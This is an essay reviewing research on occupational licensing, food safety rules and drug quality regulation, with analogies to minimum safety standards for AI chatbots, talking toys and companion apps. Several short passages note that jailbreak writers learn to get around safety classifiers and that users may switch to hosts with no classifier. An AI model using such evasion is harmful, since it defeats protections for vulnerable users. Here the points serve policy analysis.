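Occupational licensing provides real-world evidence on the effects of minimum standards, because American states introduced and tightened their rules at different times and researchers can compare the results. Under a licensing law, nobody may do the work for pay without first meeting the government's requirements. Kleiner and Park (2014), in *Life, limbs, and licensing*, contrast licensing with certification, which travel agents and car mechanics generally have but don't need to work.

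A licence usually sets a minimum standard for the seller's training, not for the service itself. According to *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020), a plumber in Rhode Island must be at least 22, have five years' experience, attend five hours of classes, pass two exams and pay $737. None of this guarantees that a particular pipe won't leak. These requirements make customers safer only if the training prevents real mistakes, the plumber applies it when nobody is checking, and people who can no longer afford a plumber don't do something more dangerous instead.

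### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence for licensing comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century. Women then mostly gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a midwife or a doctor. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compiles state records for 1900 to 1940, in which about one mother died for every 154 births. The most common cause of these deaths was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands.

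During those years 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to hold a licence. The researchers compared the change in a state's maternal deaths after its law with the change over the same years in states without one. They allowed for differences in population, in the rules for doctors, and in the quality of water and milk. For 18 states, they had death records from both before and after the law.

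Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or about 44 per 100,000 births. The effect on women who used midwives was probably larger. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so if the whole improvement came from those births, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 per cent. The table converts the paper's estimates for different laws and places into percentages.

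| Group | Fall in maternal deaths |
|---|---|
| All licensing laws | 7.4% |
| Laws that required only basic instruction | 4.9% |
| Laws that required an exam | 4.6% |
| Laws that required a midwifery school | 12.6% |
| Deaths from puerperal fever | 8.1% |
| Deaths from other causes | 6.9% |
| Towns of more than 10,000 people | 8.6% |
| Rural areas | 3.5% (could be chance) |

To test whether a general improvement in hygiene could explain the pattern, the researchers looked at deaths that midwives could not influence. Deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when the laws took effect, though better hygiene should have reduced both. Attendants sometimes hid maternal deaths by recording another cause, but deaths from other causes among women aged 15 to 44 did not rise after licensing. Maternal deaths also showed no sign of falling before the laws took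 effect.

Even undemanding midwife licensing laws saved lives. Mississippi required no exam, and officials judged an applicant on her character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether she was known to call a doctor to difficult births. South Carolina gave midwives basic instruction, mostly in what not to do, and had them attend four births supervised by a public health nurse. Midwifery school may have saved more lives than basic instruction, but the difference could be due to chance.

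Many of these laws regulated the service as well as the training. Several states banned midwives from using forceps, New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor to an abnormal labour, and New York City could inspect their homes and equipment at any time. The laws also came with training that many midwives had never had. The study can't separate the benefit of training midwives from the benefit of barring those who didn't qualify, and a government could have paid for the training without barring anyone.

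### Why a low floor was enough

Washing hands and leaving forceps alone cost almost nothing, so licensing could correct the midwives' most dangerous habits and save lives without making births much more expensive. The number of women recorded as midwives in the census rose slightly after licensing, by about 12 per 100,000 women aged 15 to 45, although this too could be due to chance. The census missed most of the neighbours and relatives who delivered a baby or two a year, so nobody knows whether the total number of attendants fell.

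Mothers were also poor judges of the danger. Richer women were switching to doctors, whom the public considered more competent, yet studies at the time found higher death rates among doctors' patients than among trained midwives' patients. Doctors may have taken on harder cases, but they also overused forceps and attended births after seeing patients with infectious diseases.

Doctors nonetheless led the campaign against midwives, and many wanted to abolish the occupation. This was an extreme form of the problem Leland warned about, in which a profession sets its own minimum standard too high. A ban would have left many women to choose between an untrained neighbour and a doctor, who might have been more dangerous than a midwife.

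Poorer customers may have gained most here, although opponents of minimum standards expect them to lose most. Deaths fell by about 9 per cent in states where the black share of the population was above the median, and did not measurably fall in the others. Black women relied on midwives far more than white women did. When deaths were split by race directly, they fell by 5.4 per cent among nonwhite mothers and 1.5 per cent among white mothers, but these records were more limited and neither result was statistically significant.

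### Dentists and nurses

Most other studies have found little benefit. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), a research centre at Utah State University, cites a review of nineteen studies by the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation. Three found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found that it worsened them, and twelve were unclear, mixed or neutral. This count gives a study of maternal deaths the same weight as a study of minor complaints, so the details of the studies matter more than the totals.

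In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) studied the licensing of dentists using the teeth of new Air Force recruits, who come from every part of the country and are all examined by the military. According to *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early version of the paper, the states they ranked as strictest failed more than a fifth of candidates in the licensing exam and made it hard for dentists from other states to move in. The loosest states failed fewer than a tenth and accepted outsiders more readily.

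Recruits from states with strict dental licensing rules had no better teeth than recruits from states with loose ones. Moving from the loosest rules to the strictest would raise dental prices by 14 to 16 per cent, and dentists in strict states earned 10 per cent more. Part of the price increase comes from rules that keep out dentists who have already qualified in another state, which reduce competition without improving anyone's training.

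Recruits' teeth also depend on diet and brushing, so this measure may miss a modest improvement in dentistry. But it has an advantage over a survey of patients because it includes young people who never saw a dentist. If strict rules improved treatment but higher prices kept some families away, the recruits as a group might be no better off.

In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) studied state rules on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Some states let them work independently, while others require a doctor's involvement or restrict what they may prescribe. Using insurance claims, they found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3 to 16 per cent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests that the restrictions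 protected doctors from competition.

The stricter rules brought no measurable gain in safety. Anderson and colleagues found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled medicines was unrelated to infant deaths. Infant deaths are a blunt measure of safety, since few depend on who carries out a check-up or signs a prescription. But Econofact, a website that summarises economic research, also describes a comparison in which stricter state laws were not associated with better primary care for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

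Relaxing licensing rules may even have helped. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health more highly after states let nurse practitioners practice independently. Those ratings may partly reflect easier appointments, and parents would rarely know about a missed diagnosis.

### Home repairs with online reviews

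Farronato and colleagues studied a website where Americans request home repairs and professionals send quotes. The site checks licences and then displays a badge, usually about six days after the professional submits the paperwork. The length of the delay is close to random, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the badge appeared. Professionals were no more likely to win a job once they had a badge, but a first customer review did improve their chances.

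The researchers also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home repairs. Fewer than 1 per cent named the licence among their three main reasons for choosing that person, and 37 per cent didn't know whether the law required one. Customers who ignore licences may be trusting the law to keep bad plumbers away, so the survey doesn't prove that licensing is useless. The published version of the paper (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

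To measure the effect of the laws themselves, the researchers scored each state's rules for 18 occupations by their requirements, such as exams, fees and experience. The average score was about that of Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who must be adults, pay $206 and pass two exams. Requirements one standard deviation stricter than average, such as Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, were associated with 2.2 per cent fewer quotes per job and 3.2 per cent higher prices. The price increase was much larger for jobs likely to cost over $1,000, though that estimate is imprecise.

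Customers who paid the higher prices were about as likely to leave a five-star review as those who paid less, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point. They were also no more likely to use the site again.

The researchers warn that a customer may not learn for years that a roofer ignored basic safety measures. If one job in 10,000 left a hidden fault that later started a fire, the 122,530 hires in the data would lead to about 12 fires. A rule that prevented half of them would raise the share of five-star reviews by about 0.005 percentage points, even if every victim left a bad review. The study is good evidence that strict licensing doesn't improve what customers notice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether it prevents rare disasters.

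### What set the midwives apart

Customers could judge a kitchen repair much better than a midwife's work. A homeowner can read fifty reviews of a painter and look at the finished wall, but mothers couldn't see bacteria, and a midwife who attended only a few births a year had too few patients for anyone to calculate a reliable death rate. Reviews could partly replace regulation for an AI homework helper, since parents and teachers will catch many of its mistakes. They can't replace regulation of its resistance to jailbreaks, which ordinary users never test.

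The harm was also severe and common. One mother in 154 died, so a 7 per cent fall in the death rate was visible in state records. Modern licensing mostly deals with harm that is either mild or too rare to measure this way, so the lack of a visible benefit is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The same problem would affect any attempt to judge a minimum standard for AI services by its results. A few years of data might show whether the standard reduced bad advice, but wouldn't show whether it reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe.

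The largest difference may be that the midwifery laws brought rules to an unregulated occupation. The states in the dental study already licensed dentists, and Farronato and colleagues left out every combination of state and occupation with no state licensing rule. Both studies therefore compare strict rules with looser ones and can't show what would happen without licensing. They do show that tightening an existing rule often raises prices and brings little measurable benefit. The midwifery results fit this pattern, since laws with only basic requirements saved lives and the researchers couldn't confirm that stricter ones saved more.

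By this reasoning, the midwifery laws are a closer match for a first minimum safety standard for talking toys, or for companion apps built on badly trained models, than for a rule that raises a big provider's free tier by a few points on tests. The free tier already does well on many tests, and further gains would cost more and prevent less harm. A first standard can still fail if nobody enforces it. By many accounts, officials enforced the midwifery laws much less strictly in the countryside, where the researchers found no clear fall in deaths.

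### What excluded customers do instead

Licensing can also make people less safe by driving them to something worse than the service it bans. According to a summary by Anderson and colleagues, Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston argued in 1979 that restrictions can lead customers to use inferior products or do the work themselves, lead practitioners to spend less time with each customer, and leave rural areas short of doctors.

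Stricter licensing could make electrical work less safe if homeowners who can't find or afford an electrician do the wiring themselves. Farronato and colleagues list Carroll and Gaston's 1981 study of electricians among those in which stricter licensing had no effect on quality or a negative one. Dangerous do-it-yourself work could explain that result, but licensed electricians might also do worse work when they face fewer competitors. If the study found no effect, the licensing requirements may just have taught electricians nothing useful.

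Even when licensing improves quality, richer customers may get most of the benefit. Farronato and colleagues cite a study by Bradley Larsen in which stricter teacher licensing improved quality mainly in high-income areas. Child care rules raise the same concern, since they can reduce the number of centres while improving those that remain open.

Some midwifery laws limited this danger through exemptions. Utah allowed unlicensed people to deliver babies in an emergency or where no licensed practitioner was available, and Missouri exempted women who didn't charge. These exemptions let some dangerous practice continue, but they also let women in remote towns get help with a birth instead of going through it alone. The 7 to 8 per cent fall in deaths already includes any harm to women who switched to a worse attendant, so the gains outweighed that harm.

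Licensing can also widen people's choices when it gives legal recognition to a service that had little or none. Kiser, an economist, studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or babies. The change mattered most for low-risk pregnancies, women with college degrees and those who paid for the birth themselves, a very different group from the poor mothers of the 1920s.

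A minimum standard for AI services could likewise push users towards cheap hosts with no safety classifier, but the risk varies by product. Parents who can no longer buy a cheap talking toy will probably buy an ordinary toy, which is safer. Someone who loses a free companion app is more likely to look for a similar character elsewhere. A regulator could estimate how many people would switch to safer or riskier alternatives by asking current users, or by tracking where users go after a popular app closes.

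## Did food safety rules make cheap food safer?

Unlike licences, which regulate the seller, food rules regulate the product or how a business makes it, so they are closer to a minimum standard for chatbots or toys. American governments have tried several kinds of food rule, so researchers can compare limits that inspectors check by testing, procedures that food plants must follow, and grades that only inform customers.

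### Milk

Around 1900, milk reached American city customers unrefrigerated and two or three days old. *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026) describes how dealers added water to make it go further and chalk to keep it white. Milk also spread typhoid, scarlet fever and diphtheria, and buyers could not see whether it was contaminated. Reformers blamed it for killing tens of thousands of infants a year.

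Cities first set standards for what milk should contain. Inspectors tested samples to catch dealers who had watered the milk or skimmed off the cream, mainly because officials wanted infants to get enough nourishment. *Estimating the Effects of Milk Inspections on Infant and Child Mortality, 1880-1910* (2021) found no clear fall in infant or child deaths. But *Safeguarding Consumers through Minimum Quality Standards*, a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the same inspections reduced deaths from waterborne diseases such as typhoid by 12 per cent after five years and 19 per cent after more than ten. This is probably because dealers stopped adding water, which often carried typhoid.

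Later rules also covered dairy farms, where city inspectors checked the health of the cows and the hygiene of the workers. Komisarow (2017), in *Public health regulation and mortality*, studied these inspections between 1900 and 1920 and found that they cut deaths from diarrhoea and enteritis among one-year-olds by 14 per cent, or 1.3 deaths a year per thousand children.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found less encouraging results for two other milk rules in 25 large cities from 1900 to 1940. One rule limited bacteria, and the other required milk to come from cows that had passed a tuberculosis test. Boston set the first bacteria limit in 1905, at 500,000 per cubic centimetre. Cities were also filtering and chlorinating their water and treating sewage, so they estimated the effects of all these measures together and allowed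 each city its own underlying trend. Filtering the water reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent. They found no reduction in infant deaths or total deaths from either milk rule, although the estimates were imprecise.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Komisarow's effect was 3 per cent of all deaths at age one, and she found none among younger babies or children aged two to four. Anderson and colleagues looked mainly at infant deaths and deaths at all ages, where her results would predict no visible change. The rules also differed. A farm inspector can tell a worker to wash, but a bacteria limit does nothing unless someone tests the milk and rejects bad batches. Milwaukee employed six full-time milk inspectors, while some other cities barely enforced their limits.

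The two studies also disagree about which cities had bacteria limits. Komisarow counted five major cities that adopted one after 1901. Anderson and colleagues say she misread an old table and left out Boston and Chicago, among others. If they are right, some of her cities may have introduced limits and inspections at about the same time, and her 14 per cent estimate could reflect both. An effect in only one of three age groups could also be due to chance. Farm inspections may have done some good, but there is little evidence that bacteria limits did.

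Pasteurisation has a much better record. The standard method in 1916 was to heat milk to 145°F for 30 minutes and cool it quickly, which by 1922 cost less than half a cent a gallon. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared cities that made it compulsory at different times between 1905 and 1936. The laws reduced deaths from a group of milkborne diseases by 16 per cent, and typhoid cases and deaths by about a third. The effect on typhoid was nearly as large as that of water filtration. Pasteurisation worked where earlier rules had struggled because heating killed germs from dirty farms and careless hauliers, whether or not an inspector had been there.

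Even these laws did little for infants. Many parents may already have been protecting their babies by boiling milk or buying it pasteurised. The bacteria limits probably encouraged pasteurisation, because farmers found them hard to meet without it and many cities exempted pasteurised milk. By the mid-1920s, most large cities reported that more than 90 per cent of their milk was pasteurised, though few had made pasteurisation compulsory.

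Pasteurisation was also easier on farmers than testing their cows. When Chicago required tuberculosis tests in 1908, farmers fought the rule, and the Illinois legislature banned every city in the state from requiring the tests. Several cities later let farmers keep selling milk from untested cows if it was pasteurised.

### The 1996 meat rule

*Economic Assessment of Food Safety Regulations* (Crutchfield, Buzby and colleagues, 1997) describes a 1996 US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rule that combined a required procedure with a test. Under the procedure, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, every federally inspected slaughter and processing plant had to identify and monitor the points where meat could become contaminated, such as a grinder. Government inspectors also tested products for salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and set a maximum share of positive samples.

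By 2004 the USDA Economic Research Service was citing a report of further reductions in salmonella under the new system. This is weak evidence that the rule caused the decline, because the rule soon covered all these plants and left no similar group for comparison. Plants were also improving for other reasons. According to the agency's industry survey, *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, plants spent about $380 million a year and invested another $570 million to comply between 1996 and 2000. They also invested $360 million in food safety that the rule didn't require.

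The service had forecast in 1997 that safer production would save $1.9 billion a year in health costs. The rule needed to achieve only a fifth of those savings to cover the industry's yearly spending.

The cost per pound was small on average. The regulator had predicted 0.12 cents, and the survey average for beef and poultry slaughter plants was about a third of a cent, which was higher partly because it included the extra workers that plants had to hire. The economist John Antle's estimates, as the USDA Economic Research Service recounts them, vary much more. The rule cost between 0.3 and 1.9 cents a pound if plants had already reached 90 per cent safety, and between 2.3 and 17 cents if they had reached only 50 per cent, presumably because dirtier plants had to make more improvements. Production costs were roughly 60 cents a pound for poultry and $1.15 for cattle, so the top of that range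 would have been a heavy burden, but the survey average was far below it.

In the survey, small plants had much higher costs per pound than the largest ones, a difference the averages hide. But the USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing for Safer Food*, a 2003 report by Michael Ollinger and Valerie Mueller, found that sanitation and process control took about the same share of costs at small plants as at large ones. Both findings can be true because small plants tend to make specialised products. If a giant plant makes ground beef for $1 a pound and a small one makes smoked sausage for $4, and each spends 1 per cent of that on safety, the small plant pays four times as much per pound but is no worse off.

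A small plant that sells plain meat at the same price as large plants has a harder time, because it spreads the fixed cost of writing a safety plan over far fewer pounds.

Ollinger and Mueller estimated that the rule raised meat and poultry prices by about 1.1 per cent, which few shoppers would notice. The rule mattered more to the plants, which have little control over the price of the meat they buy. Some plants closed, and the clearest pattern was that large slaughter plants and processors of any size were more likely to close if their sanitation was poor. This doesn't show how many plants closed because of the rule, but it suggests that skimping was a bad long-term strategy, even though weak process control saved plants about $500,000 on average. They warned that plants might be more tempted to skimp under the new rule, and that this might require more enforcement.

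A court ruling weakened the rule's salmonella testing requirement. In 1999 the US Department of Agriculture tried to shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat from other suppliers, after it repeatedly failed the salmonella tests. The company argued that the salmonella had arrived with the meat, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't close a plant for failing the tests. The maker of a cheap app built on a badly trained model could similarly argue that the fault came with the model, which is another reason to apply the standards to the model's developer as well.

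### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years and closed any that scored below 60 out of 100 twice in a row, but customers rarely saw the scores. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display a grade. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. The minimum score for staying open did not change, and customers could still buy cheap food from a C restaurant.

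Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that compulsory hygiene grades raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene did. Customers evidently cared about hygiene once they could see it, because revenue then rose by 5.7 per cent for restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent for those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent for those with a C.

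They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. This result was important because the higher inspection scores alone were not reliable evidence that food had become safer. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, which suggests that inspectors were overlooking violations to spare restaurants a B.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Using data that went back much further, Ho and colleagues found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the grades began. The outbreak came mainly from contaminated eggs and was already fading when grading started. Salmonella rates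 fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

| Year | Los Angeles County, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties and found the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading policy between 1995 and 1999. The method also assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-borne admissions were falling there while other digestive admissions were rising. When the researchers dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect fell to roughly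 zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Los Angeles County had over 20,000 restaurants to inspect once or twice a year, so any benefit should have started there and spread slowly. Instead, admissions fell across the region at once, which the outbreak explains much better.

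Nobody has overturned the findings on scores and revenue, which Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to tell how much cleaner kitchens really became. The grades also became less informative as more restaurants earned an A. The share with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, and NBC 7 San Diego found that 96.4 per cent of the county's inspections scored 90 or above. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that letter grades give a strong incentive to manipulate scores just below a cut-off.

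New York City's restaurant grades may have worked better. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of the state. A regional outbreak could distort that comparison in the same way.

In Southern California, egg producers probably deserve much of the credit. They began testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and monitoring critical points in production, much as the meat rule required. As with pasteurisation, controls at the source protected customers in every restaurant, whatever its hygiene grade.

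### Procedures, tests and the small producer

A test lets a small producer find its own cheap way of being safe, but a good producer can fail it by bad luck. Suppose a rule allows at most one contaminated sample in ten. A clean plant, where 5 per cent of the meat is contaminated, will fail about 9 per cent of the time, and a dirty plant, with 20 per cent, will pass about 38 per cent of the time. If the rule instead allows at most five contaminated samples in fifty, those error rates fall to about 4 and 5 per cent. But a small plant can't spread the cost of fifty laboratory tests over its sales as easily as a large one can.

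Chatbots are easier to sample than meat. Ten thousand short exchanges with GPT-6 Luna cost $3 at list prices, so a regulator could test a small firm's app as thoroughly as a large firm's. Someone would still have to grade the answers, and grading would cost no less for a small firm.

Under a rule that requires a procedure, a plant that follows its plan complies even if one batch goes wrong by bad luck. But writing the plan and keeping records takes staff time, and a plant can keep perfect records and still produce dirty meat. For a toy maker with five employees, a hazard plan could cost more than testing the product.

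Pasteurisation was a procedure too, but it was cheap per gallon, easy to check, and worked on almost any milk. The nearest equivalent for a cheap chatbot is a classifier that screens every answer, because it can catch some of what a poorly trained model lets through. The recommended temperature for pasteurising milk changed only from 145°F to 142°F between 1916 and 1932, because typhoid bacteria don't adapt to heating. But a rule that specified a particular classifier could be out of date within months, because people who write jailbreaks learn to get around it.

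## Did quality rules make cheap medicines safer?

People often can't judge the quality of a medicine or a chatbot's advice even after using it, whereas someone who drinks bad milk may suspect it the next day. A patient who takes a weak antibiotic usually can't tell what went wrong, because many infections clear up without treatment and some resist even a good drug. Similarly, a chatbot user who follows wrong advice about a rash that would have healed anyway will probably think the advice was good.

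Governments set two kinds of minimum standard for medicines. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must prove that the drug is safe and, in most rich countries, that it works. Its factories must then follow rules on hygiene, testing and record-keeping, so that quality stays consistent. For AI, the first standard would be a test of the model before release, and the second would be a check on the service people get day to day.

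### The American law of 1962

Under a 1938 law, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over tests on people. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist Seidman illustrates the burden on companies with the example of Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

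Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old law because one of its medical officers, Frances Kelsey, thought the drug's tests were inadequate. But doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets for "experimental" use, and American women who took them gave birth to ten babies with deformities. An AI rule that exempted any product labelled a preview would leave a similar gap.

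The economist Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether the effectiveness rule was worth its cost. New chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He estimated how many would have appeared without the law by fitting a formula to earlier years, based on the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The formula predicted 41 a year, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

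Losing drugs does no harm if they were useless, so Peltzman checked whether doctors had been wasting money on new drugs before the 1962 law. Suppose advertising persuades doctors to prescribe 100 bottles of a new tonic a month. If experience then cuts this to 60, the other 40 bottles were a mistake, but if prescriptions stay at 100, the doctors were right the first time. Peltzman found that demand for new drugs hardly fell as they aged, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. By the figures Seidman reports, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and information and another $50 million in weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

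This method works only if doctors learn from experience, and Seidman points out that they generally can't learn much that way without large controlled trials. A useless cold remedy can sell steadily for decades because colds go away on their own, so steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works.

Peltzman also checked the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, in which 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 looked ineffective or poor value next to an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He gave this little weight, partly because there was about a 7 per cent risk that the difference was due to chance. But the figures are also consistent with the law having halved the share of doubtful drugs. In his favour, the 16 doubtful drugs from 1960–62 lost about 13 per cent of their market share each year, so doctors were learning to avoid them.

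Economists have since proposed other causes for part of the fall in new drugs. Peltzman's own comparison with Britain allows for some of them. America's output of new drugs fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain's, while his formula implied 66 per cent over roughly the same years. The law probably caused much of the decline, but it is much less certain that patients were worse off, especially as the paper left out drug safety and so did not count any benefit from preventing another thalidomide.

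Approval delays would matter more for AI services, which change every few months, than for medicines. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's free model in August 2026, it answered hard medical questions better but did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. A six-month approval process would have postponed both changes.

### Chile's test for copies

Most cheap medicines are generics, copies that other firms can sell once the original's patent has expired. Since 1984, American generic makers have been able to skip the original's animal and clinical trials if they prove bioequivalence, meaning the body absorbs the copy at the same rate and to the same extent. This test costs them far less than the trials it replaced. Chile's older rules covered production standards and safety, so introducing the same test there added to generic makers' costs.

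*Quality Regulation and Competition* (Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre, 2022) studied what happened next. Chileans paid for about 80 per cent of their pharmacy purchases themselves, and the government did not control prices. Original drugs cost about ten times as much as unbranded generics, which firms sell under the chemical name, and branded generics about six times as much. Even so, unbranded generics had only a quarter of the market in 2010. Officials hoped that proof of quality would persuade people to buy them and that prices would fall.

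The test cost $48,000 to $240,000 per drug, while the median drug brought in $99,100 a year. The government phased in the rule at different times for different active ingredients, and mostly enforced it when a drug's five-year licence came up for renewal. The researchers used both differences in timing to measure how regulated each market was. For example, if the government announced the rule for a heart drug in January 2012, and its two generics were due for renewal in January 2013 and January 2016, then by January 2014 the rule would fully apply to the first generic and the second would be halfway to its renewal. The researchers would count that market as 75 per cent regulated.

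The study compared 115 molecules month by month from 2010 to 2017, allowing for lasting differences between molecules and for changes that affected all of them. Before the first deadlines, prices and the number of products followed similar trends across the groups. The table shows the effect of going from no rule to full enforcement. Small markets are molecules with below-median revenue in 2010.

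| | All markets | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs on sale | −21% | −30% | −13% |
| Average price paid | +13% | +26% | +5% (could be chance) |
| Total sales | −4% (could be chance) | −8% (could be chance) | No change |

A rule intended to lower drug prices instead raised the price of unbranded generics by about 18 per cent, while the prices of originals and branded generics showed no clear change. More than half of the overall increase in prices came from drugs that were already on sale, which suggests that the surviving firms faced less competition.

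The true effect on sales could be anything from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. An earlier draft of *Quality Regulation and Competition* reported a fall of 20 per cent. The evidence from Chile therefore doesn't show whether some patients stopped buying medicine.

### Did Chilean patients gain?

Atal and colleagues could not observe quality directly, so they inferred it from which firms left the market. If a generic looked profitable enough to pay for the test but disappeared anyway, their model assumes it couldn't have passed. By this estimate, 96 per cent of branded generics met the standard before the rule, compared with 67 per cent of unbranded ones. Drug recalls and harmful reactions did not increase, but these mostly reflect safety and are a poor guide to whether a tablet delivers its dose.

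The inference is reasonable but fragile. A firm might drop a good drug because it had a better use for the money or couldn't get a laboratory slot. Testing laboratories were so short of capacity that the government extended most deadlines. The model also assumes that a firm with a bad generic can't improve it.

With these estimates, consumers gained about $36 million a year, or 3.7 per cent, and firms' profits barely changed. If people's remaining dislike of certified generics is mere prejudice, the gain to consumers rises to $64 million. It came mainly from buyers no longer having to allow for the chance of a dud. According to Atal and colleagues, this accounted for 87 per cent of the increase in the value that buyers placed on unbranded generics. (A later passage in the paper reverses the split, but the underlying estimates support 87.)

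The model also predicts that the rule raised unbranded generics' share of the market by 11 percentage points. Their share grew from 25 to 38 per cent between 2010 and 2017, but the direct comparison showed no sign of faster growth where the rule had taken effect. The evidence that the rule reduced the number of products and raised prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that consumers benefited overall.

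The researchers used the model to compare the rule with two alternatives. In one, the government pays for the tests. In the other, called disclosure, makers of generics must still pay for the tests, but a drug that fails can stay on sale and buyers can see which drugs have passed. The figures are changes from having no rule, and the total gain includes firms' profits and the cost of any subsidy.

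| | Makers of unbranded generics | Their average price | Consumers' gain per year | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | −28% | +30% | $36.1 million | $35.3 million |
| Minimum standard, free tests | −20% | +13% | $40.3 million | $33.4 million |
| Disclosure | −4% | +19% | $36.7 million | $31.1 million |

Consumers do about as well under disclosure as under the minimum standard, and far more sellers survive. The minimum standard has a larger total gain because fewer firms spend money on staying in the market, but a government that cares more about patients than about duplicated costs could ignore that advantage. Free tests help consumers most, particularly in small markets, where they nearly halve the fall in the number of firms.

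Chile also often accepted certificates from places with strict regulators, such as the United States and the European Union. The researchers estimated that certification cost about $185,000 for a drug from a developing country and under $7,000 for one from a developed country, though the second figure is very uncertain. Small countries could similarly save money by accepting each other's tests of a widely used AI model.

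Bioequivalence might be a useful pattern for cheap apps. Instead of repeating every safety test, a toy maker could show that its product answers a large sample of children's questions the way the tested model does. It would need extra tests for anything it had changed on purpose, such as the toy's personality.

### Pills that nobody checks

Minimum quality standards do little if nobody enforces them. In a 2011 study by Roger Bate, Ginger Jin and Aparna Mathur, covert shoppers bought 899 samples of eight kinds of medicine in 17 low- and middle-income countries. Fifteen per cent of the samples failed at least one laboratory test. The failing drugs were 14 to 19 per cent cheaper than the others after adjusting for local conditions, so a low price was a warning sign, but many cheap drugs passed and some expensive ones failed.

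The cost of obeying the law may contribute to the problem. *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, a pilot study, argues that the high cost of registering a medicine affects the quality manufacturers choose. Writing about India in *From courts to markets*, Chatterjee, Mohapatra and Estay describe enforcement as a particular challenge for countries with fragile institutions.

Competition helped improve the quality of medicines, as enforcement is meant to do, in the Indian city of Hyderabad, where the pharmacy chain MedPlus was opening shops among small independent ones. Daniel Bennett and Wesley Yin sent mystery shoppers to the independents to buy two common antibiotics, and had a laboratory test the samples. They explain in the World Economic Forum's *The secret weapon in the fight against counterfeit drugs* (2014) that they surveyed 20 markets before the chain arrived and again a year after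 it did.

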